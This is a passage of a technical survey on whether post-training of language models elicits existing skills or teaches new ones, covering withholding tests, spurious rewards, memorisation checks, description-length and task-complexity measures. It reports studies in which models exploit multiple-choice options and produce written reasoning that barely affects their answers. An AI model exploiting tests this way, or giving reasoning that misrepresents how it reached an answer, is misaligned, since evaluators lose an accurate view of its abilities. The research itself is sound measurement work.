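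Some later documents must also have got past the filter, because the model can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. The conversational version is even less suitable for tests of absence, because its training used modern Claude models to judge its answers and take part in dialogues. The comparison with the twin is flawed in the other direction, because some of the gap in programming may come from bad scans rather than from the absence of computers. In a controlled experiment, training on raw machine transcriptions of old texts was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

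### From small tasks to large models

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tasks with at most a few dozen parts. They show that reinforcement learning can improve a model's performance on combinations it has never practised, at least when the model sometimes succeeds at the start. We can't use them to estimate how much of a large commercial model's ability arose this way. Their results depended on whether SFT had included a few chains of two, or whether reinforcement learning had begun with short problems, and developers of closed models rarely disclose such details.

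Three of the studies looked for similar patterns outside their invented tasks. In a study by He and colleagues, a model trained on requests that need one call to a software tool did poorly on requests that need several, whereas training on several calls helped with both. Park and colleagues examined Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes computer-checked proofs. In the examples used for its SFT, 35% of the proofs with two subtasks had most of the work in the second. After reinforcement learning, this was true of 29% of the model's own proofs on the same problems. The drop is consistent with the difficulty of such structures in Countdown. Kong and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained for reasoning on 643 mathematics problems and found that the reasoning version combined short sequences of steps in more varied ways.

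All three results are consistent with the small experiments, but the researchers did not know in any of the three cases that the combination was absent before training. Qwen's pretraining data is not public, and any large collection of web text contains mathematics and programs that combine familiar steps in many ways. Researchers can still give a closed model an invented function in the prompt, but that tests what the model can learn from a prompt, not what its post-training added. To test what post-training added, they would need the base model, the freedom to train it, and a skill they had invented.

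## Withholding part of the input or the training signal

A researcher who can't train a base model on an invented skill can still withhold part of the input or training signal in an ordinary test and see whether the result changes. If a model answers questions about a passage equally well without the passage, it didn't need it. Similarly, if random rewards improve a model almost as much as correct ones, most of the improvement didn't require correct rewards. In both cases, something else can produce the result, but the test doesn't identify that other cause or prove that it produced the result when nothing was withheld.

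### Answering without the question

A partial-input baseline is the score a model reaches without part of the input that the task should require. A standard example is natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the usual procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. The researcher deletes part of the input from every training and test example, trains a new model from scratch on what remains, and tests it. On SNLI, a large data set, their model was right 70.1% of the time when it saw only the hypothesis, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels. People had written the hypotheses to fit a given label, and their word choices partly revealed the label.

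Researchers can withhold part of the input from a large language model by shortening the prompt, without retraining the model. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four models on multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks, showing them the four options but not the question. In eleven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the model clearly beat always choosing the most common letter. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where it picked the right option 58.5% of the time. People wrote the right answers in HellaSwag and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have helped. The prompts also included 5 to 25 solved examples, from which the models may have learned some of the shortcuts they used.

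Balepur and colleagues then tested whether memorisation explained the result. They showed the models each question with four identical copies of the right answer, or with four blanks, and asked for the correct letter. Only a model that remembered the letter could succeed, and the scores hardly rose above the baseline. This test would miss a model that remembered the answer's text but not its letter. Judging each option separately explained only part of the result, so the models probably also compared the options. For instance, if three options are odd numbers and one is even, the even one stands out.

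They also asked the models to guess the missing question and then answer it. On ARC, a set of school science questions, there were 43 cases where LLaMA-2 wrote a question that one of the options answered and then chose the right option. In 42% of those cases, its question meant the same as the original. Reconstructing a question from its answer options takes knowledge and some reasoning, so a model that scores high on the options alone is not always using a shortcut.

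### The input's contribution in bits

Accuracy only records whether the right answer came first. Pointwise V-information, which *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) introduced, uses the probability of the right answer instead. For an input x and an answer y,

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x\to y)=\log_2 p(y\mid x)-\log_2 p(y\mid\varnothing)$$

where the symbol ∅ stands for an empty input. In the original procedure, a researcher fine-tunes one model on inputs with their answers and another on empty inputs with the same answers. V is the family of models from which both come.

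Suppose a yes-or-no question has the answer "yes", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 without the question and 0.9 with it. The question then provides log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85, bits of information about the answer. If the question had lowered the probability to 0.25, the value would be −1 bit. The average of these values over a data set is the data set's V-information, which can't be negative.

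V-information counts only the information that a given model family can use. In ordinary information theory, an encrypted letter carries as much information as the plain one, as long as the key is fixed, but a model that can't break the code gets nothing from it. Processing an input can therefore raise its usable information, as *Data Checklist* (2024) points out. Training can do the same by changing the model instead of the text. If a base model gets 0.1 bits from a question and its trained version gets 1.5, the trained model can use something in the question that the base model could not. For multiple choice, conditional V-information fits better because it keeps the options in the prompts with and without the question, so it measures only what the question adds.

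The measure can mislead because its maximum depends on how well the model predicts the answer without the question. If a trained model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 without the question, the question can add at most log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 bits, however well the model uses it.

### Why both models need both tests

A trained model's partial-input score doesn't by itself show what training changed. Suppose a base model and its trained version take the same multiple-choice test, with and without the questions.

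| | With the question (%) | Without the question (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Trained model | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Gain from training | 40 | 37 | 3 |

The usual test would show a gain of 40 points, but 37 of those points appear even when the model never sees a question. Only 3 points depend on the question, so the model mostly learned to pick likely options.

Now suppose the base model had scored 76 with the question and 75 without it, and the trained model's two scores were the same as in the previous case. The conclusion would be different, because the shortcut was there before training and the whole gain of 4 points depends on the question. Telling the two cases apart requires testing the base model.

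The 3-point figure combines four measurements, each with its own error. With 1,000 questions and independent errors, its standard error would be about 2.9 points, so the true value could easily be zero. Using the same questions in all four tests usually reduces the error, but a study designed to measure a single score may still be too small for this comparison.

### Shortcuts the baseline misses, and shortcuts the model doesn't use

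Feng and colleagues warn against trusting a low partial-input score. They built a version of SNLI with a code word in each sentence. When the premise contained A, the code words B, D and F in the hypothesis stood for "true", "open" and "false", and when it contained C, they stood for different labels. A model that sees only one of the sentences can do no better than chance, but one that sees both can get every example right by looking up the pair of code words, without understanding either sentence.

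They found a milder case in the real data. Their classifier scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised the hypothesis-only score to 74.6%, so that one word solved about 15% of the examples that had seemed to require the premise. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added word was "camera". A camera doesn't contradict crying, but children near cameras in the training data were usually smiling, and the model had learned that pattern.

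A high partial-input score can also mislead. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained one model on only the hypotheses in SNLI, which scored 70%, and another on complete examples, which scored 91%. They then picked examples in which a simple model could find the label by a shortcut, and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. For the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert, they replaced a premise that placed her in a green field with one in which she crosses the Sahara on the ox.

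They wrote 600 such examples, half from SNLI and half from a related task. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep giving the old label and fail nearly all of them. The full model got about 73% of the SNLI half right, but only 42% of those where the label changed from "open" to "true". It had evidently learned to use the premise, even though the hypothesis alone was often enough.

The trained model with scores of 80 and 75 might also use the question when it is given and answer from the options alone when it isn't. The scores would look the same if it ignored the question in both cases. Rewriting each question so that another of the four options becomes correct would show whether the model uses the question, but this would take a lot of manual work.

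### Reasoning models and answer options

Models that reason at length before answering can exploit multiple-choice options more. In algebra, for example, a model can substitute each option into the equation instead of solving it. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and varied whether a model saw options at all, whether "none of the above" sometimes replaced the right one, and whether the model could reason before or after seeing them. Large models that reasoned after seeing the options tended to score much higher than they did without options.

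*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) comes close to the full comparison of four scores. It used GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier, to train a model to reason. Accuracy rose more when the model saw the complete question than when it saw only the answer options, so some of the gain depended on the question. With only the options, longer reasoning brought no significant gain for GPT-5 Mini, Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even so, the models' written reasoning about complete questions often used the same strategies as their reasoning about the options alone.

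*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports a similar test on 400 legal questions that had passed a filter against this kind of shortcut. When told to reason step by step, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 619 tokens instead of 4.

| Prompt | With the question (%) | Options only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 73.8 | 34.3 |
| Reason step by step | 80.5 | 38.8 |

Reasoning added 6.7 points with the question and 4.5 points with the options alone. The second gain was too small to distinguish from noise, and the paper concludes that without a question there is nothing to reason towards. That may be true, but the table is weak evidence for it, because the 2.2-point difference between the gains is also well within the noise for 400 questions.

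### Random labels in a prompt

A researcher can also leave the input alone and corrupt the signal the model should learn from. In the simplest case, which needs no training, a prompt might contain several film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and then a new review for the model to label. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced such labels with random ones across a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, and performance hardly fell. The examples helped by showing which labels were possible, what kind of text to expect and how to lay out an answer. The models must have learned the link between, say, a bored tone and a negative review in earlier training.

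In *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), random labels significantly lowered performance on almost every data set when the examples closely resembled each test item. A model may copy the label of a near match, which works well only if that label is right. Random labels would also ruin performance on any task with an arbitrary rule, such as calling reviews "blue" if they mention a street, because the labels are the model's only source for the rule. Testing with random labels therefore separates familiar tasks from new ones rather well, as long as the examples aren't near copies of the test items.

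### Random rewards in reinforcement learning

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did the same to RLVR. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model pretrained on a lot of mathematics, and changed only the reward rule. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before RLVR.

| The model earns a reward when its answer... | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| is correct | 29.1 |
| matches the starting model's most frequent answer | 27.1 |
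| matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| wins a coin toss | 21.4 |
| contains a filled-in answer box | 13.8 |

Rewarding Qwen by coin toss produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though a coin toss carries no information about mathematics. The same spurious rewards nearly always failed on models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, and some runs made those models worse. The OLMo 2 models improved significantly only with correct rewards. Qwen's gain from the coin toss must therefore have come from what it learned in earlier training.

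Random rewards can have a systematic effect because GRPO uses clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can move in one round, typically to 20% above or below its old value. Once the probability leaves that band, only rewards that push it back have an effect. Inside the band, random pushes cancel out on average. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work through two cases in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and the corrections at the two edges balance. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper edge is 1.02, which no probability can reach. The token never gets a downward correction but sometimes gets an upward one, so it becomes more likely.

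Random rewards strengthen what the model already tends to do. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared, and performance rose or fell by chance from run to run.

One habit that became more common was writing Python code as part of a solution without being able to run it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. If random rewards had only raised the share of answers with code to its final 95.6%, without changing either accuracy, the score would have risen by about 10 points, roughly half of the actual gain.

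A prompt had a similar effect without training. Forcing the model to begin its response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same words lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%, because its code was worse than its reasoning in words.

Shao and colleagues repeated the training but withheld the reward from any answer containing "python". The reward for a filled-in box then stopped working, but the reward for particular wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH500, so code was not the only cause of the improvement. With correct rewards, the share of answers containing code first rose, then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words. Two runs can end with similar scores for different reasons, so the 7.7-point gap between the coin-toss and correct rewards doesn't measure everything the correct rewards taught.

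The starting score of 49.4% is also open to dispute. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better should at least beat its own base model with a good prompt, which requires no training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much better without the official chat template, a fixed layout for conversations that these models had not learned to use. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the level it reached without the template. If the base model was badly prompted, the first of the four scores in the table would be too low, and the difference would be wrongly attributed to training.

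### Cutting questions short to find memorised benchmarks

Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that random rewards worked on Qwen partly because it had already seen the test. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem, or sometimes less, and let it continue. In one example, they gave only the first 40%, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued with the exact missing words, which ask when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then solved the problem. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question.

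The table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a problem, reproduced the rest word for word, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two benchmarks appeared after the Qwen2.5 models, so they serve as a control for guessing how such problems usually end. Guessing sometimes works when less of the problem is withheld. Given 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the problems and Llama 10%, although neither model can have seen them. Given only 60%, guessing no longer works, so the scores on the older benchmarks are very strong evidence of memorisation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH500 problems, against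 2.4% for Llama.

Memory is a less certain explanation for the gains from random rewards. Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps and trained the same Qwen model on those with 5 and 10. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, until its typical answer was closer to the truth than the best of 16 answers from the starting model. Sixteen is a small number of tries, though, and base models often catch up after hundreds. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

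They conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's general strength in mathematics, explains the earlier result. But their arithmetic problems are not only new; unlike MATH500, they are long calculations with decimal answers, so a model may have no better existing approach to switch to, such as writing code. The reward also differed, giving partial credit for answers close to the right number. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which a model that had memorised only the answers could not do.

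Both explanations may be partly right. On AIME 2024, the coin toss and the wrong-answer reward each raised the score by about 10 points. On AIME 2025, which the model can't have memorised, every reward except the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This difference fits memorisation, but each AIME has only 30 problems.

Later studies haven't settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems were uncontaminated because they don't appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but the model may still have seen the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall, and treats questions that went from wrong to right during training as leaked. The model may have got some of these right because it began to write code. A better check would compare the gains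 on problems whose text the model can complete when given 60% of it with the gains on problems whose text it can't. Removing the problems from the pretraining corpus would be more decisive, but would require retraining the base model.

### Descriptions of a model's activations

Researchers sometimes look for new knowledge inside a model rather than in its answers. A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer while it processes a text. Some tools pass these numbers to a second language model, which describes them in words. If the description for a trained model mentions a fact that the description for its base model lacks, training may have added that fact. But the second model may instead have inferred it from traces of the input text in the activations.

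Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with an input-only control, in which the second model got the text but no activations. The second model had to name, for example, the currency of a country that the first model had read about. The table gives the average share of correct answers over six kinds of fact for two methods, LIT and Patchscopes.

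| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the control on average, so a good score on this test is not evidence that a description draws on information in the first model.

The researchers then trained the first model on biographies of fictional people with made-up countries, foods and games. The second model had not learned these facts, and both methods scored zero on all six, although the first model had learned them. In a reversed experiment, only the second model had learned the facts, so the methods should have found nothing in the first. They still gave the "right" answer 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and the fact. Some of these hits were probably luck, since each fact had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes was scored as correct if any of its many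 outputs was right. Still, a researcher using such a method could easily credit the first model with knowledge that only the second has.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, got a better result by training models to predict the outcomes of withholding tests. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed. After training on these outcomes, a copy of Qwen3-8B predicted them exactly in 83.4% of cases and a Llama model in 58.1%. Without this training, Qwen3-8B did so in 8.9%.

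Both trained models saw the same text, so the text can't explain the gap between them. But even without insight into its own workings, a copy of Qwen can answer the question as if there were no hint, and its answer will usually match the original Qwen's. This gives it an advantage over Llama, which has to guess what a different model would do. Ruling out this explanation would require showing Llama the answers that Qwen gives without the hints and measuring how much of the gap remains.

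### Whether the written reasoning affects the answer

After RLVR, a model often writes longer or different reasoning, and it is tempting to read the new skill off the page. That works only if the reasoning affects the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, test this by cutting the reasoning short. They stop it after the first k of its T tokens, force the model to answer, and record the probability pₖ of the answer that it gave after the full reasoning. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

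$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, applied here to just two outcomes, this answer or any other. Suppose the reasoning has 200 tokens, and the probability of the final answer is 0.2 for the first 100 and 0.9 from then on. The divergence between 0.2 and 0.9 is about 0.28, and it applies to half the tokens, so the CIR is 0.14. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, the CIR is zero, and the model had settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning.

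Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle. The CIR fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. On a puzzle that required several changes to a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

The CIR can also be low because the model finds the answer in its first 10 tokens and spends the other 190 restating it. In the example, this lowers the CIR to 0.014, even though those 10 tokens decided the answer. Yu and colleagues therefore also trained the model to answer directly, with no reasoning. They separated out the puzzles where the CIR ended below 0.15 and the reasoning did little to help a second model find the answer without seeing the question. On these puzzles, training with reasoning ended about 5 points behind training without it, while on the rest it ended 18 points ahead.

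For the first group of puzzles, RLVR mainly improved the model's direct answers, and its written reasoning is a poor guide to what it learned. A little supervised fine-tuning can change this pattern. On eight puzzles with a CIR near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on 64 worked solutions from o3-mini, a stronger model, with the final answers removed. After the same reinforcement learning, the CIR reached about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and accuracy also ended higher. The solutions may have taught the model a method it lacked, or made it use one it seldom tried. Sampling the original model many times to see whether it ever produces such solutions would help distinguish these explanations.

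## Measuring how much information training had to add

Training should need to add far less information to bring out a skill the base model already has than to teach it a new one. Similarly, a French speaker needs only a short instruction to answer a letter in French, while someone who has never learned the language needs years of lessons. Several groups of researchers have applied this reasoning to language models and measured the information in bits, but they disagree about which bits to count.

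### The cost of an answer in bits

Suppose two people have copies of the same model, and one wants to send the other the correct answer to a question. With a suitable code, an answer that the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to send. An answer with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 0.99 takes almost none. This number of bits is also the model's loss on that answer, which SFT is designed to reduce.

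In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) use message length to measure what training adds. They imagine that Alice has n questions with their answers, while Bob has only the questions. Both have the same base model and follow the same training recipe. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's current predictions and sends it to Bob. Both then train their copies on that answer, which keeps the copies identical, and Alice uses the updated model to encode the next one. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any parameters. The total length of her messages is the sum of the losses, each measured just before the model trained on that example.

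Some of this cost has nothing to do with learning, because even the finished model can't predict every answer perfectly. The excess description length (EDL) subtracts that part:

$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i-n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model trains on it, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose the losses on four examples are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 bits, and L_test is 0.1 bits. The messages take 2.0 bits in total. Encoding them with the finished model would still take 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 bits, so the EDL is 1.6 bits.

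Two training runs with the same scores before and after can have very different EDLs. If a model learns the task from one example, its losses on four examples might be 1.0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an EDL of 0.9 bits. Another model might have losses of 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9 and reach the same test loss of 0.1 only after many more passes over those examples. The later passes require no extra bits, since Bob already has the answers, but the EDL is still 3.4 bits.

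If the extra passes made the model overfit, its test loss could rise enough to make the EDL negative. Donoway and colleagues prove that this can't happen on average as long as no training step is expected to make the model worse on new examples.

### Simple cases

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified cases to show what the EDL measures. If the labels are coin tosses, each one takes 1 bit to encode before training, and a new one still takes 1 bit afterwards, so the EDL is zero even if the model has memorised a thousand training labels. The EDL therefore excludes anything that doesn't help with new examples, and researchers can shuffle the labels as a control.

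A single example can teach a model a lot. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. If the answer is "yes", it rules out the other seven. The model gave "yes" a probability of 1/8, so this label provides 3 bits of information, although there are only two possible labels. Once the model has the right rule, it can answer every later question, so those 3 bits can greatly improve its performance. Donoway and colleagues state that one example can contribute at most the logarithm of the number of labels, which is 1 bit here, but that limit holds on average and not for a surprising label like this one.

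Rare inputs have the opposite effect. If training teaches a rule that saves 5 bits on each question it applies to, but it applies to only 1% of the test questions, the average test loss falls by just 0.05 bits. To check whether training added a rare but dangerous skill, it is therefore better to measure the EDL on questions that require that skill than on a broad test.

The most useful comparison is between one large gap in knowledge and many small ones. In the table, one model only has to identify which of its skills the task requires, which takes a single example. The other has to learn 100 unrelated facts from examples that each show one fact at random. In both cases, the loss on a question falls by 5 bits once the model has identified the skill or learned the relevant fact.

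| Training examples | One skill to select: total EDL (bits) | Per example | 100 facts to learn: total EDL (bits) | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.26 |
| 180 | 5 | 0.03 | 271 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.005 | 500 | 0.50 |

After ten examples, the second model has learned at most ten of the hundred facts. Its test loss is still high, so subtracting that loss cancels most of the length of the messages. The EDL per example rises until the model has been trained on most of the facts, then falls once further examples mainly repeat them.

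Donoway and colleagues use total EDL and EDL per example to distinguish elicitation from teaching, which Li and Liu call capability creation. In elicitation, the total EDL is small relative to the improvement, and the EDL per example falls steadily as the data set grows. In teaching, the total is large and the EDL per example rises at first.

A researcher can easily miss that initial rise. In the table, someone who tested only 180 and 1,000 examples would see the EDL per example fall in both cases. The answer format can also hide the rise. If a model has to write "The answer is 12" rather than "12", it learns the wording from a few examples, and the resulting early drop looks like elicitation even if the model hasn't yet learned how to find the answer. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer, or teaching the format separately beforehand.

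### Teaching the skill in advance

The companion paper, *Bits That Count* (2026), tests these predictions on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters, except for one trained on simple stories. When a model already had a skill, a few bits from a single example were often enough for it to reach a large fraction of its best performance. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the EDL fell to nearly zero.

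In their most informative experiment, Donoway and colleagues changed what the model knew beforehand. They first taught it a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, and then trained it on a task that used the skill. They report that this preparation reduced the information needed for the second task by a factor of about 10 to 100, and that EDL per example fell steadily instead of rising at first. Like the experiments with invented functions, this is much better evidence than a comparison between tasks that seem familiar or unfamiliar.

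The EDL of the second lesson doesn't include the bits the model absorbed in the first, so it measures only what training added to a particular starting model. The experiment also covers the two clear extremes. A base model that gets each step of a calculation right half the time falls between them, and its EDL probably will too, with no natural point at which elicitation ends.

The companion experiments also give limits for adapters, which are small sets of added parameters trained while the rest of the model stays unchanged. For elicited skills, adapters fell behind full fine-tuning once the EDL exceeded roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter. For taught skills, the limit was above 1 bit per trained parameter. Storage capacity alone can't explain the lower limit, because the same kind of parameter held at least ten times as much for taught skills. Donoway and colleagues do not identify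 the reason. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, measured storage more directly and found that adapters hold a couple of bits per trained parameter, though the number of parameters was a poor guide to the exact figure.

### Counting the parameters that had to change

Other researchers count how many parameters they have to train instead of using losses. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap required training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

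Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning to train only 13 of the roughly 8 billion parameters in a Qwen2.5 model. The model then solved 91% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Each parameter took 16 bits, so the whole change takes up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. On harder mathematics benchmarks, they kept 90% of the improvement while training a thousandth as many parameters as usual. This fits other evidence that Qwen2.5 models need to learn little more to solve many mathematics problems, such as their large gains from coin-toss rewards.

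The change fits in 26 bytes, but finding it took far more effort than that size suggests. There are about 4 × 10⁶² ways to set 208 bits, and the reinforcement learning had to find a good one by having the model attempt problems and scoring the results.

A small share of a model's parameters can also hold a lot of information. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained an adapter with less than 0.03% as many parameters as its model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The adapter recovered 73% to 90% of the gains from full fine-tuning on three benchmarks. On AIME 2024, the score was 23.3% before training, 50.0% with the adapter and 60.0% after full fine-tuning. But 0.03% of 32 billion is nearly 10 million parameters, which take up roughly 150 million bits. Ward and colleagues trained the adapter on 1,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, about 10 million tokens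 in total, so it had enough capacity and data to learn something new from a stronger model.

### The shortest program that reaches a target

Nobody can directly compare 1,000 examples with 13 parameters or a prompt. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* puts them on one scale by measuring the length of a computer program. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, the task complexity is

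$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min\{\text{length}(P):\ \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The measure is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use the model. The model's parameters and the standard Python libraries don't count towards the length. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that a pretrained model makes a short program enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a long one.

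No general method can find the shortest program, so the researchers built many working programs, each of which gives an upper bound. They tried three kinds:

- Some programs contain training examples, compressed with the model's own predictions. The program unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.
- Some contain an adapter that the researchers trained in advance. Its parameters usually take 16 bits each.
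- Some contain a compressed prompt with worked examples, with or without an explanation of the task in the style of URIAL.

Prompts usually gave the best scores among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest.

The pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. If this was one of the prompt programs, the Python script took up 3,704 of those bits, leaving 654 for the prompt, or about 82 characters of plain text. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures similarity to human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

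These programs are far too short to teach a model to read English and do arithmetic. The researchers also tried their methods on an Olmo3-7B model with random parameters, and its best score on GSM8K was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version. Nearly all of the performance reached with the short programs must therefore have come from pretraining, although the starting scores may be low partly because the models had no indication that they should write down an answer.

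Higher scores required much longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as long as the one that scored 6 points lower. Even the longest programs did not raise its score much further.

### Before and after post-training

The same measurements on different checkpoints show that the required program is much shorter after post-training. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, and about 25 million bits on IFEval, a test of following instructions. After post-training, making the program longer than 10,000 bits had little effect. The paper describes post-training as making accessible what the model learned in pretraining.

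The numbers also fit the possibility that post-training wrote the missing information into the parameters, so the program no longer had to contain it. A model that had learned something completely new would show the same drop. Results for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, suggest that something like this happened. Its pretrained version never exceeded 58.4% on GSM8K, even with a 50-billion-bit program that replaced the whole model, while the post-trained version reached 82.8%. A better program might have reached 82.8% from the pretrained model, but nobody has found one, so there is evidence that the skill was already there only up to 58.4% accuracy.

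Developers had also included GSM8K's training problems, or synthetic problems based on them, in the post-training of both models. The paper acknowledges that this could partly explain the drop, and adds translation and natural language inference tasks to separate the two effects. Training on such problems is legitimate, but a model trained on them has already received much of what the long programs contained. The paper also counts only the first stage of training as pretraining, so the comparison probably includes the stages in between. In those stages, SmolLM3 processed another 3.2 trillion tokens, nearly a hundred times as much text as in its post-training.

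Both figures are upper bounds, so subtracting 10,000 bits from 5 million does not give the amount of information that post-training added. If someone found a 20,000-bit program that worked equally well on the pretrained model, almost all of the difference would disappear.

### What counts as superficial

Researchers who reject the superficial alignment hypothesis often point to the continued gains in the long tail of these curves. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples. Performance in mathematics, programming, instruction following and reasoning over several facts followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in examples multiplies the score by about the same factor. A model might score 20% after 100 examples, 30% after 1,000 and 45% after 10,000. Raghavendra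 and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification", because a model that only had to learn a style should stop improving much sooner.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replies that the amount of information needed depends on the target score. A short program may reach 72% while 78% may require a much longer one, so quick early progress and slow later progress can both be real. This reconciles the findings but makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because the paper deliberately sets no maximum program length or minimum score for a task to count as superficial. A power law contradicts the original hypothesis but is compatible with almost any version that lacks such limits.

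The power law doesn't prove that the later examples taught new skills, because they may instead have made existing skills more reliable, as reinforcement learning often does. Measuring the EDL per example along the same curve would help distinguish the two.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* instead defines superficial knowledge by which part of the model has to change. The last layer of a language model, the output layer, computes the scores for the next token. The researchers retrained only this layer in Llama-2 base models, so that their predictions matched those of Llama-2-Chat as closely as possible. They call whatever the model gains this way superficial, because the layers that relate tokens to each other stay the same. The table shows the results in per cent.

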